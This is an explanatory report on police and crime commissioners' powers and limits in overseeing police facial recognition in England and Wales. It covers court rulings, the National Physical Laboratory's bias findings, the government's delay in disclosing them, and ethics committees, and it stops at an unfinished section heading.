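# Criticism of Police and Crime Commissioners as overseers of police AI and facial recognition

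## What power does a police and crime commissioner have over police facial recognition?

A police and crime commissioner (PCC) is an official elected by voters in England and Wales to set a police force's priorities and budget and hold its chief constable to account. The job covers everything the force does, which now includes using facial recognition, software that measures a face in an image and compares the measurements with those of stored photographs. Critics have argued that PCCs and their national association lack the technical knowledge, information or independence to oversee this software and other police algorithms. The law gives PCCs no power over some of what the critics object to.

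Parliament created PCCs in the *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011* to replace police authorities, the committees that had supervised forces, and voters elected the first PCCs in November 2012. The original scheme had PCCs for 41 forces, according to the *Police and Crime Commissioner Guidance* (2024) from the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC). The City of London kept its police authority, and the Mayor of London took on the equivalent role for the Metropolitan Police. Mayors have since taken over the role in Greater Manchester, West Yorkshire, South Yorkshire, and York and North Yorkshire, leaving 37 PCCs after the May 2024 elections. The government plans to abolish the post in 2028. The APCC is a membership body for PCCs and for the mayors and deputy mayors who do the same work. It advises and lobbies but has no regulatory power.

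### Powers and their limit

A PCC's broadest power is the police and crime plan. Section 5 of the Act requires each PCC to issue a plan that sets the force's objectives, and the chief constable must have regard to it. A PCC could use the plan to press the force to publish the results of every facial recognition deployment. But a chief constable who has considered an objective can depart from it for good reasons without breaching that duty.

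Funding is a stronger constraint, because section 21 gives the PCC control of the police fund. The *Policing Protocol Order 2023*, signed by the policing minister Chris Philp, is the statutory document on how PCCs and chief constables should deal with each other. It requires all funding for a force to come through the PCC, who decides the budget in consultation with the chief constable.

Section 38 lets a PCC appoint the chief constable and, after a set procedure, suspend or remove one. A police and crime panel, made up mostly of local councillors, can veto the appointment by a two-thirds majority and can ask the police inspectorate for a professional view of a proposed dismissal. In London, the King appoints the Metropolitan Police Commissioner on the Home Secretary's recommendation. A PCC is unlikely to dismiss a chief constable over the use of a facial recognition van, but the power to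 do so gives chief constables a reason to take a PCC's questions seriously.

Of the PCC's powers, the right to information probably matters most for overseeing an algorithm. Under section 36 of the *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011*, a chief constable must give the PCC any information on policing matters that the PCC requires. As originally enacted, the Act also lets the PCC specify the form of the information, and publish it or make the force do so. A PCC can therefore require test results, accuracy settings or a count of mistaken stops. Under the Protocol, a chief constable should also keep the PCC regularly informed of decisions and operational activity, without waiting to be asked.

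Operational independence limits these powers. Under this principle, the chief constable, not an elected politician, decides how officers use police powers and tools. Section 2 places every force under the "direction and control" of its chief constable, and the Protocol states that a PCC must not "fetter" the force's independence. The Protocol's examples of direction and control include the decision whether to deploy officers, but none concerns adopting a new technology. The Protocol also states that no statute defines operational independence, and it cites the inspectorate's description of the principle as "fluid and context-driven".

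*Greater clarity on operational independence vital to maintain police impartiality* (Jacques, 2024) reports the inspectorate's finding that legislation and guidance do not adequately define the boundary between police independence and democratic accountability, and that chief constables and PCCs do not always understand where their roles divide. The APCC draws the boundary in its members' favour, describing on its website a "shared responsibility with chief constables for decisions to deploy new technologies". That is defensible if "deploy" means bringing a technology into a force, which takes money and planning, but if it means sending a van to a high street, section 2 gives the decision to the chief constable.

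### Two kinds of facial recognition, and who else watches them

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of images of wanted or missing people, and immediately alerts officers to possible matches. Retrospective facial recognition compares an image from a past event, such as a doorbell recording of an assault, with stored police photographs. Forces run these retrospective searches on the Police National Database (PND), which UK forces share.

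Most of the public argument concerns live facial recognition, but retrospective facial recognition is far more widespread. Every force in England and Wales uses it, for thousands of searches each month, according to the Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). At least 13 forces had used live facial recognition by December 2025. South Wales and Gwent also had an app that let officers photograph someone in the street and search for a match on the spot.

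The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the force chooses the threshold above which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false positives, which are matches between images of two different people. A longer watchlist also produces more false positives, because the software compares each passer-by with every image on it. In National Physical Laboratory tests completed in 2023, at a threshold of 0.6, one face in 6,000 produced a false positive against a watchlist of 10,000 images, compared with one in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000.

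Results on the street have been roughly similar. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces in London between January and early September 2024. The Metropolitan Police raised its threshold to 0.64 that summer and counted 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025. The threshold and the length of the watchlist are policy choices, and a PCC can ask about both without being able to read code.

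PCCs are among several overseers of police facial recognition. The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who is appointed and not elected, reviews police use of biometrics and encourages forces to follow a code of practice on surveillance cameras. The police inspectorate inspects forces, and a PCC can bring it in to examine a particular subject. The courts decide whether a force has acted lawfully if somebody brings a case. The Home Office's guide lists two regulators and three oversight bodies, and PCCs are in neither group. It names them at the end of its outline of the legal framework, after the forces' own policy documents.

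### What the courts and the College of Policing have required

Much of the present rulebook goes back to Ed Bridges's lawsuit against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and no document set criteria for location. The court also held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty by not doing enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias. It rejected the argument that the technology was disproportionate, because the judges thought the effect was negligible for a passer-by who was neither matched to the watchlist nor stopped.

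The College of Policing, the professional body that sets standards for forces, described this judgment mildly in *Police use of live facial recognition technology* (2021), telling the public that the court had found "a sufficient legislative framework" and had identified some issues to address. Holgate and Farbey later put it more severely, saying that the legal framework in South Wales "lacked the quality of law needed to avoid arbitrariness".

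National guidance followed in March 2022. Under it, forces should set criteria for watchlists and locations and publish a register of deployments. A superintendent or more senior officer should authorise each deployment in writing, though an inspector can do so in an emergency. In *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the College of Policing*, Fraser Sampson, who then held that commissioner's post, welcomed the commitment to "lawful and ethical" use.

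The College of Policing's guidance sets few specific requirements for PCCs. The College's announcement, *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* (2022), says chief officers "should involve their elected police and crime commissioner to provide oversight". The guidance itself, *Live facial recognition*, includes a line on developing "chief officer and PCC (or equivalent) strategic governance", separate where possible from operational decisions. That line does not specify how often the two should meet, what papers the PCC should see or what happens if the PCC objects.

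The Metropolitan Police adopted a much more detailed policy in September 2024, and the High Court upheld it on 21 April 2026. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The court rejected their argument that the policy still let officers put cameras in almost any busy part of London, because the force may use the technology only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where it has specific intelligence that someone it is looking for will be present. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that part of London.

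The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes the policy's chain of command as "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer. The safeguards it sets out are largely internal: written authorisation, a compulsory proportionality assessment, a commander who can halt a deployment, and a Technology Board that answers to the force's management.

The claimants did not contest the policy's proportionality or its compliance with the equality duty, and Page (2026) comments in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The campaigners are raising money for an appeal through Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. The judges stressed that the merits of the technology were not their concern, and that Parliament or the common law has entrusted such policy choices to public authorities. A ruling like this one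 therefore does not settle whether the police should scan shoppers' faces at all. For a resident who thinks they should not, the PCC, or the mayor who does the job, is the local politician whose duties include putting that view to the chief constable.

### From buying the software to stopping a person

In November 2021 David Tucker, head of crime and criminal justice at the College of Policing, described to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee the decisions involved when a police force starts using live facial recognition: buying the technology, setting a force policy, approving a deployment and choosing whether to stop someone (*New technologies and the application of the law*, 2021).

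A PCC has the most power before the force buys the technology. Tucker said the chief constable is responsible for the purchase and for making sure that the product has passed proper tests. But the chief constable spends money that the PCC allocates, and needs the PCC's consent to enter into contracts under Schedule 2 to the 2011 Act. The PCC can therefore ask for the test results and the price, delay the purchase until they arrive, and refuse to fund it.

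Facial recognition can reach a town even if its PCC refuses to pay for it. Central government supplied ten facial recognition vans to forces in August 2025, and Devon & Cornwall Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) allows trained staff from another force to support a deployment. A formal collaboration agreement between forces would still need the PCC's agreement.

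Next the chief constable sets the force's policy on who may go on the watchlist, where the cameras may stand and what score triggers an alert. Tucker said that this decision called for consultation and public accountability. A PCC cannot veto the policy, but can ask for changes, publish objections, write an expectation into the police and crime plan, or urge the chief constable to wait for advice from an ethics committee. Alun Michael, then PCC for South Wales, told the same hearing that he had discussed acceptable uses at length with his deputy chief constable, and that the courts had taken no interest in that scrutiny, only in whether the force had acted legally. His force nevertheless lost in *Bridges* over gaps in its policies, which his scrutiny had evidently not closed.

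Forces differ in the role they give the PCC at this level. Under the Devon & Cornwall policy, in effect from 13 July 2026, the PCC's office provides "an external oversight and scrutiny perspective". Dorset Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) took effect three days later and shares long passages with it verbatim, but its section on oversight bodies lists several national bodies and an internal board under an assistant chief constable, not the PCC. The omission does not reduce the legal powers of Dorset's PCC, who can still demand information under section 36.

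Once a policy is in force, the PCC has a much smaller role. In Devon and Cornwall, a superintendent approves each deployment after consulting a chief officer, and the policy classes that authority as "an operational one". PCCs have not disputed this. Darryl Preston, PCC for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, told the Lords that he spoke to his chief constable most days but that deployment was an operational decision. Devon & Cornwall Police usually announces a deployment seven days ahead, which gives the PCC a week to ask why the location was chosen. The PCC can object publicly but cannot postpone or cancel the deployment.

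At the last level, an officer looks at an alert and decides whether to approach someone, and the PCC has no part in this until afterwards. On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Thompson near London Bridge with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Under the force's present policy, an alert alone should not justify an arrest, search or detention. Somebody wrongly matched can complain or sue, and Thompson received a settlement. A PCC monitors complaints against officers and can require figures on false alerts and the stops that followed. This oversight may change the policy for the next deployment.

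This sequence hardly fits retrospective searches. The College's guidance excludes them, as do the Devon & Cornwall and Dorset policies. Every force already uses the PND, a shared national system, so a PCC has no new local purchase to hold up, and the public sees no van or street sign when an officer runs a search. The PCC's remaining option is to require the force, under section 36, to disclose how many searches it ran, for which offences, and how many matches were wrong.

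## Do commissioners know enough, and are they told enough, to question an algorithm?

A PCC's right to demand figures from the chief constable is only useful if the PCC knows which figures to ask for and the force has them. Some critics say that PCCs do not understand the technology well enough to question it. PCCs themselves have complained that the police and the Home Office do not give them the facts. Training or expert staff would help a PCC understand a test result, but would do little if nobody had told the PCC about the test.

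### The Lords' questions in 2021

On 23 November 2021 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee questioned Alun Michael and Darryl Preston, who jointly led the APCC's work on data and bioethics. Because of that role, they should have been among the best-prepared PCCs. David Tucker of the College of Policing and Paul Taylor, a psychology professor who had become policing's first chief scientific adviser that May, appeared with them.

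Baroness Primarolo, a Labour peer, asked who would be accountable if an algorithm turned out to be biased in its design. Taylor named the chief constable, working with the PCC. Primarolo objected that "having 43 different structures of accountability is not going to work clearly" when a tool had infringed somebody's rights. Michael defended local accountability, saying that central direction of all 43 forces would worry him more. Primarolo called the result opaque, and Michael replied that it was opaque only to someone "looking for one system and a centrally controlled police force". She said that she was looking for principles, and did not pursue the point.

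Michael conceded that the Home Office plays a significant part in technologies that every force uses. His case for local accountability therefore applies much better to a facial recognition van in Cardiff than to a search of a national database.

Preston gave Primarolo a more practical answer, which was that somebody whose rights a flawed system had infringed could use the police complaints procedure, which he monitored, and ultimately go to court. A person stopped by officers in the street can do that, but it is harder to see how it helps someone whose custody photograph comes up wrongly in a database search, because that person may never find out.

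Lord Blunkett, a former Home Secretary, described companies in California offering local police free trials of products that were then hard to remove. He suggested that the police's new science advisory council did not feel able to certify tools for forces. If nobody at the centre knew what was valid, he asked, "how the hell do 43 chiefs of police and their PCCs understand it?"

Taylor had already conceded much of this. He said that testing a new tool in every permutation "requires a level of resource that we simply do not have", which left PCCs and chief constables "only partially informed". He did not think policing could simply hold suppliers responsible either, since they might then have to do so much testing that the product was no longer worth developing. His admission applies to chief constables as much as PCCs, and is more about a lack of evidence than of expertise.

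South Wales Police, Michael's own force, had met this problem. Computer Weekly's *Police tech needs clear legal rules, says biometrics regulator* recounts how the Court of Appeal noted in the *Bridges* case that NEC, the force's Japanese supplier, had refused to reveal the details needed to test its software, citing commercial confidentiality. Even a PCC with expertise in machine learning would have met the same refusal.

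Michael's answer to Blunkett was "constant challenge and questioning", both within forces and between them. Preston admitted policing had not always been an intelligent customer, and hoped two national bodies, the Police Digital Service and BlueLight Commercial, would improve its purchasing. Baroness Shackleton asked whether the PCCs gave the technology regular check-ups, like a car's MOT. Michael said they did in South Wales, where his chief executive ran meetings at which the force had to answer questions, some from councillors and the public. Preston held a public meeting with his chief constable and had an independent panel that examined stop and search. He expected to use the panel for biometrics too, though his force had not yet deployed some of the tools. He added that a PCC could call in the police inspectorate for more detailed subjects.

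These are real channels for questions. But neither PCC named a test result that had led him to change or refuse a tool, or said who in his office could interpret one. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked Preston what training officers received in new technologies, he called it an operational matter and passed the question to the other witnesses. Lord Ricketts then raised reports of a 40% false positive rate in OxRec, an Oxford University tool for predicting violent reoffending, and asked whether such a figure could ever be tolerable. Tucker did not know the case, and neither PCC commented when invited to. The hearing was running short of time, so their silence proves little. Still, an elected official needs no scientific training to have a view on how many errors the public should tolerate, because that is a political question as well as a technical one.

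### The committee's report and the government's reply

On 30 March 2022 the committee published its conclusions, warning that AI tools were spreading without proper oversight (UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights*, 2022). It found no clear line of accountability when a tool was misused or failed, and said individual forces had "neither the resources nor the expertise" to evaluate products systematically, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022). The committee wanted a national body to set minimum scientific standards and certify each tool before any force used it.

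That finding on expertise was about police forces, but Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative member of the committee, criticised PCCs directly when the Lords debated the report in November. Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022), the official record, quotes him as saying "They lack the necessary expertise." He added that low turnout at some of their elections also left them short of authority. Hunt relied on his dealings with one PCC, which had given him "no reassurance at all", and offered no example of a PCC mishandling a technology.

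By then the government had rejected the committee's main recommendations. In its June 2022 response, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations*, the government said that forces needed no further central guidance on accountability because holding them to account was the PCCs' role. This hardly addressed the peers' concern, since they had doubted whether local accountability could work for tools that nobody had properly tested.

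Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the Home Office minister, made a better case in the November debate (Hansard). He said that technical and regulatory bodies advise, regulate and oversee chief constables and their PCCs, and named the chief scientific adviser, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the inspectorate. On this view, a PCC needs no more technical training than a minister does, as long as the specialists pass on what they know.

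Sharpe also reassured peers about bias, citing American tests of the algorithm that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police used. But every force was also searching the PND with software from another company, Cognitec. Wilding and Boffey later reported, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that Home Office tests of that software in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

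### What the National Physical Laboratory found

In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, to test the PND software independently. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, including custody-style portraits, smartphone photographs and selfies. Some volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and others from the police cadets. The researchers searched for their faces among about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. The volunteer's own portrait was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

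The software ranks the stored faces by similarity and returns a list of candidates. With no threshold, it put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the right person is not in the database, and all of them are wrong. The laboratory therefore measured how often a search for an absent person returned at least one face above a given threshold. Similarity scores differ between algorithms, so these thresholds cannot be compared with the Metropolitan Police's 0.64 for live facial recognition.

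| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

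At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. A threshold of 0.9 removed all the false positives, but the software then missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

A false positive in this kind of search directly affects somebody with a custody photograph, not the unknown person in the doorbell recording. The software puts them forward as a possible suspect, and they are usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person recorded. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong top-ranked candidates, although only about 7% of the searches would be for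 them. The real proportions will be different, because the PND's roughly 19 million images are not evenly balanced like the test database. The test photographs were also generally clear, which street footage often is not.

### Who knew about the bias

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), through which chief constables coordinate, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. It can be roughly inferred from the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, which puts the chance of finding the right person at over 99% "at the operational setting". In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false positive. Yet the summary and the public guide *Police use of facial recognition* both describe the problem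 as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and affecting "some demographic groups". A PCC who relied on that description would not have learned which groups were affected or how large the difference was.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, who obtained NPCC documents. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

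Those percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, even the 0.9 threshold found more than nine in ten of the people who were there. The much steeper fall in real searches could mean that police images were far poorer than the test photographs, or that many of the earlier candidates had been wrong. Whether the reversal was justified depends heavily on which explanation is right, and a PCC could have asked the force to check a sample of the lost matches.

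The Home Office says in its defence that a trained operator and then an investigating officer review every possible match, and that nobody treats a match as evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches, though nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match. The Home Office also said it had bought a replacement algorithm and asked the inspectorate to examine how police use the existing one.

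The Home Office published the laboratory's findings on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. The ICO had found out only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

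### The APCC's explanation

Three PCCs and a deputy mayor responded for the APCC the day after publication. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote that the failures had been "known for some time" but that nobody had shared them with the affected communities or with "leading sector stakeholders". They concluded that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards". They added that if there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, that was "more by luck than design".

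The record supports their complaint about secrecy, but it does not entirely excuse PCCs. Any PCC could have used the statutory right to information to ask whether anyone had tested the PND search for bias. Preston and colleagues do not claim that a PCC asked and was refused. The question did not require much expertise, and peers had repeatedly raised bias four years earlier, at the Lords hearing where Michael said that PCCs and chief constables were "constantly inquisitive". A PCC might also have asked how old the software was. Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

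More technical knowledge would have helped PCCs with follow-up questions. A PCC who did not know that the search had an adjustable threshold could not have asked why the NPCC had raised it and then lowered it. But a lack of technical knowledge cannot be the main explanation, since the ICO, a specialist regulator, did not know about the bias either. Any chief constable who knew about the bias and did not tell the PCC fell short of the standard set in the Protocol.

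The larger difficulty is that the PND search is national. The Home Office bought the algorithm, and the NPCC decided on the threshold. A PCC has a right to information from the local chief constable, but not from the Home Office or the NPCC. A PCC who had discovered the bias could have made it public, or pressed the local force to run fewer searches and check the results more carefully, but could not have changed the national setting. The APCC speaks for PCCs nationally but has no such right to information. Primarolo had pressed Michael in 2021 about technologies that are "deployed nationally", but his answer about local accountability did not resolve this problem.

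### What forces know about the tools they buy

Even a cooperative chief constable can tell a commissioner only what the force knows. In a submission dated 13 May 2026 to the government's review of police force structures, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, warned that forces were acquiring biometric and AI tools without fully understanding them. He had spoken to or heard about such forces, according to Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026).

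The warning also draws on a survey of forces' public surveillance cameras that Webster's office carried out in 2022, before he took the post. The survey found no evidence that forces applied the national decision-making model, the police's standard framework for important operational choices, when they bought new equipment. Police Professional does not give the response rate or the number of forces concerned, so its account does not show how common the problem is. The survey is also several years old and covered camera systems in general, not facial recognition alone. Webster said he would repeat it in summer 2026.

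Webster criticises forces rather than PCCs, but if forces have been buying tools they do not understand, PCCs' consent to the contracts has not been much of a check. PCCs cannot rely on Webster's office to provide that check either, because his small team audits forces only periodically. He told the review that proper scrutiny of all 43 forces every year had always been "an impossible task".

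## Are elected commissioners independent enough of the police?

A PCC with expert staff and full information could still be too close to the force to judge its technology fairly. PCCs who fund a new tool and answer to voters for crime have good reasons to want it to succeed, yet they must also hold the chief constable to account if it fails. A PCC who has paid for facial recognition and praised it in the local press would have to admit a mistake to find fault with it.

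This conflict of interest can arise even when everyone is honest, and it also applies to a new custody suite or a burglary squad. Residents can judge for themselves whether burglars are being caught, but they depend on the force and the PCC to tell them how often the software picks out the wrong person.

On the other hand, PCCs are not meant to be neutral. A candidate who wins after promising more facial recognition may legitimately press for it. But the job does require a willingness to contradict the chief constable, preferably in public.

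### South Wales and Hertfordshire

Alun Michael, the South Wales PCC, worked closely with his force on facial recognition. He told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee in 2021 that South Wales was the first force to deploy the technology, and that there was "a lot of internal discussion" about it. He and his deputy chief constable discussed which uses were acceptable and how to open the technology up to the public, and they invited people to come and see the facial recognition van. Michael therefore helped to set the limits of a technology that he also had to scrutinise, and he did much of this in private.

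Michael considered these discussions to be scrutiny, and they may have been good scrutiny. A PCC who objects before a deployment can prevent a mistake instead of criticising it afterwards. But Michael did not tell the peers about any use the force had wanted that he had opposed, so we cannot tell from his account how hard he pushed.

Michael also pointed to an ethics committee "appointed by me and the chief constable to be an independent check". He and the chief constable referred new deployments of technology to it. The two had therefore chosen the people who checked their decisions, though those people may have been quite willing to disagree with them. Michael said that he and chief constables were well aware of the danger of getting too close to a supplier, but nobody asked him whether a PCC could get too close to a chief constable.

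Michael also argued for mutual challenge between the APCC and the NPCC, whose relationship he called "a very healthy model". He cited a two-day conference the week before at which PCCs and chief constables had questioned each other about bias and trust. Outsiders can hardly assess this kind of challenge unless someone publishes what changed as a result.

Jonathan Ash-Edwards, the PCC for Hertfordshire, does more of this work in public. He questions his chief constable at a monthly webcast meeting. Before the meeting of 12 February 2026, he announced that he would ask how the force's first pilot of live facial recognition, at Cheshunt in December, had gone, how the force would maintain public confidence and where it would use the technology next. According to the official note, the Hertfordshire PCC's *Accountability and Performance Meeting* (2026), the chief constable reported that the technology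 had worked as intended and that there had been no arrests.

Any resident could watch this exchange, which is a clear advantage over the private discussions in South Wales. But Ash-Edwards was not a detached questioner. According to the Hertfordshire PCC website, he welcomed the trial when the force decided on it, while promising to scrutinise it. In his February announcement he said he was "keen to see more use" of the technology, and that his office's surveys suggested residents supported it. None of his three advertised questions was about whether the force should continue.

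The force used the technology again in Watford on 27 February and made four arrests. The Hertfordshire PCC's *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) deployment in Watford results in four arrests* (2026), a news item on his website, described the operation as "highly successful". Ash-Edwards put facial recognition back on the agenda on 12 March, along with the force's use of artificial intelligence, according to the Hertfordshire PCC's note of that meeting. He has returned to the subject repeatedly and in public, but as a supporter of the technology. Residents who oppose it can hear the chief constable's answers, but would have to look elsewhere for someone to argue against it.

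### What PCCs and chief constables say about each other

Simon Cooper, who teaches criminal law at the University of Essex, interviewed PCCs, chief constables and members of police and crime panels about how they work together. He summarised the results for a House of Commons inquiry into the first ten years of PCCs, quoting five PCCs and five chief constables anonymously. The interviews covered police accountability in general, not facial recognition.

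Some chief constables said their PCCs pressed them hard. One said "I am grilled" and thought the questioning was more continual and detailed than under the old police authorities. Another said constant questions from the PCC had improved the force's work. But a third said "Absolutely not" when considering whether the PCC asked difficult questions every day. One PCC suspected that some chief constables only paid lip service to their PCCs.

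Several interviewees worried about how much depended on the PCC and chief constable getting on. One said that nobody could mediate if they fell out, but that the relationship could also be "too cosy". A chief constable pointed out that a PCC who has appointed a chief may find it difficult to criticise that choice later. The same difficulty would arise over a technology the PCC had chosen to fund.

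One chief constable said that the force's analysts prepared the performance figures and that the PCC's only analyst "just has a quick look at what we present", so the PCC was in effect trusting the force's data. With algorithms, this means that even a PCC on terrible terms with the chief constable could have no independent view of how many false alerts there had been.

Cooper also found the opposite danger, that chief constables who feared dismissal would stop challenging their PCCs. One interviewee said that one PCC "runs the police". The chief constable does not control such a PCC, but the PCC would be an even worse judge of the force's technology because he or she would in effect have made the decisions about it.

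These interviews suggest that the relationship varies, but they are weaker evidence of how often it goes wrong. Cooper describes part of the research as a limited study that needs further testing. Many of the harshest comments are about other people's areas. For instance, the chief constable who worried most about weak PCCs had only praise for his or her own.

Witnesses gave MPs a similar account in November 2023, in the Home Affairs Committee's *Police & Crime Commissioners* (2023). Gavin Stephens, the NPCC chair, had been a chief constable under three PCCs. He had answered questions at public forums, on livestreams and in town halls, but said there was no set model. James Daly, a Conservative MP, objected to scrutiny that "happens in a room" as often as the PCC likes. Sir Thomas Winsor, a former chief inspector of constabulary, confirmed that some chief constables met their PCCs very regularly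 but privately.

Winsor also said that the public got a much better service where the two worked well together. This is a reasonable defence of the friendly relationship that critics distrust, but it does not show that the PCC in such a partnership is checking the technology, since a force can cut burglary and still search its databases carelessly.

Elected overseers do sometimes confront the police. Winsor told the MPs about two cases, neither involving technology. A PCC in South Yorkshire sacked the chief constable, David Crompton, and the Mayor of London forced out the Metropolitan Police Commissioner in 2022. Crompton later won in court, and Winsor's investigation found that the mayor had acted unfairly and outside the proper procedure.

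### Panels and elections

The police and crime panel is supposed to notice if a PCC is too enthusiastic about a technology. Cooper's interviewees had a very low opinion of these panels. "We are toothless," said one panel member, explaining that the panel could require a PCC to answer questions but could do nothing about an obviously inadequate answer. One PCC called the panel "a blight on my landscape". Winsor thought panels tended to scrutinise the police, when their job was to scrutinise the PCC.

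The elected London Assembly scrutinises the mayor. In February 2026, one of its Green members published *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical account of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology. Garbett drew on her own tracking of deployments and presented the result as an "alternative story" to the force's report of the previous year. She wrote that she was not opposed to technology and had seen its benefits while working in the NHS. Her report is an example of open political disagreement about live facial recognition from outside the mayor's office.

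PCCs can reply that they answer to the voters. One told Cooper so more bluntly, adding "so sod the PCP", meaning the police and crime panel. Elections give PCCs an authority that no appointed regulator has. But voters have a single vote to judge everything a PCC has done, and PCCs have rarely made technology prominent in what they offer voters. APCC research published in 2022 found that only 37% of police and crime plans included biometrics and forensics, the lowest figure for any priority. The post is also due to be abolished in 2028, so a PCC who backs facial recognition now will probably never have to defend it at an election, although a mayor may.

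### Ethics committees

A data ethics committee is a panel of outside members that advises a force or its PCC on proposed uses of data and algorithms. It could provide some of the independence that a PCC lacks. Paul Taylor, policing's chief scientific adviser, told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee in 2021 that all forces had ethics committees. He named the Metropolitan Police, Lancashire, Thames Valley and West Midlands as examples of forces that had set up specialised ones for new technology. Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the Justice and Home Affairs Committee, asked how many forces had a specialised committee, but none of the witnesses gave a number.

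The West Midlands committee was the first of its kind in UK policing. It advises both the PCC and the force, and examines AI projects that the force proposes to use in real operations. Its chair, Marion Oswald, described it as "an ongoing experiment" and studied its work as both a participant and an observer in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022).

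The committee has raised awkward points. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) mentions a system that the consultancy Accenture built to combine many of West Midlands Police's datasets, including its stop and search records. The committee warned that the system might be biased. Stop and search records partly reflect whom officers choose to stop, so an algorithm that learns from them can repeat those choices. Intelligence reports are a different problem because they are less reliable than records of proven offences.

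*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, September 2024) later examined the committee more fully, after about five years of its work. The researchers interviewed committee members, police officers, data scientists and community representatives, and reviewed the committee's documents. They found that the committee had supported operational policing without impeding it, according to the University of Northampton's *Northampton researchers help set the course for ethical use of artificial intelligence*.

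Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* explains that Oswald led this study of the committee she chairs, though other team members did the interviews and analysis. The finding should reassure a chief constable who fears delay, but it is less help to somebody who fears that the police ignore outside advice, because a committee can avoid impeding the police either by persuading them or by having no effect on them. The researchers also concluded that members needed enough time in meetings to understand the technical details and how officers would use the results.

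The committee can advise but cannot stop a project. If it objects and the force wants to go ahead, much depends on whether the PCC sides with the committee. Oswald (2023) seems to have recognised this. Writing to the government about AI regulation on the committee's behalf, Oswald called for reviews that were properly resourced, built into how public bodies develop and buy AI, and "championed" by senior leaders and those with political oversight.

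South Yorkshire's PCC strengthened his independent ethics panel before facial recognition became common there. In *PCC Blog 183*, from early 2024, he told residents about the technology's benefits and its past errors, particularly with Black women's faces. He called a proposal to let police search driving licence photographs "an invasion of privacy that needs careful consideration". He then appointed Jamie Grace, a law lecturer who specialises in police technology, to the panel, which was to advise both him and the force.

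West Midlands, South Yorkshire and South Wales had panels that served both the PCC and the police, so a shared panel does not by itself show that the PCC is too close to the force. A better test is whether the panel can choose what to examine and publish its objections, because a PCC who overrules published advice has to explain why.

### Fraser Sampson's view of elected oversight

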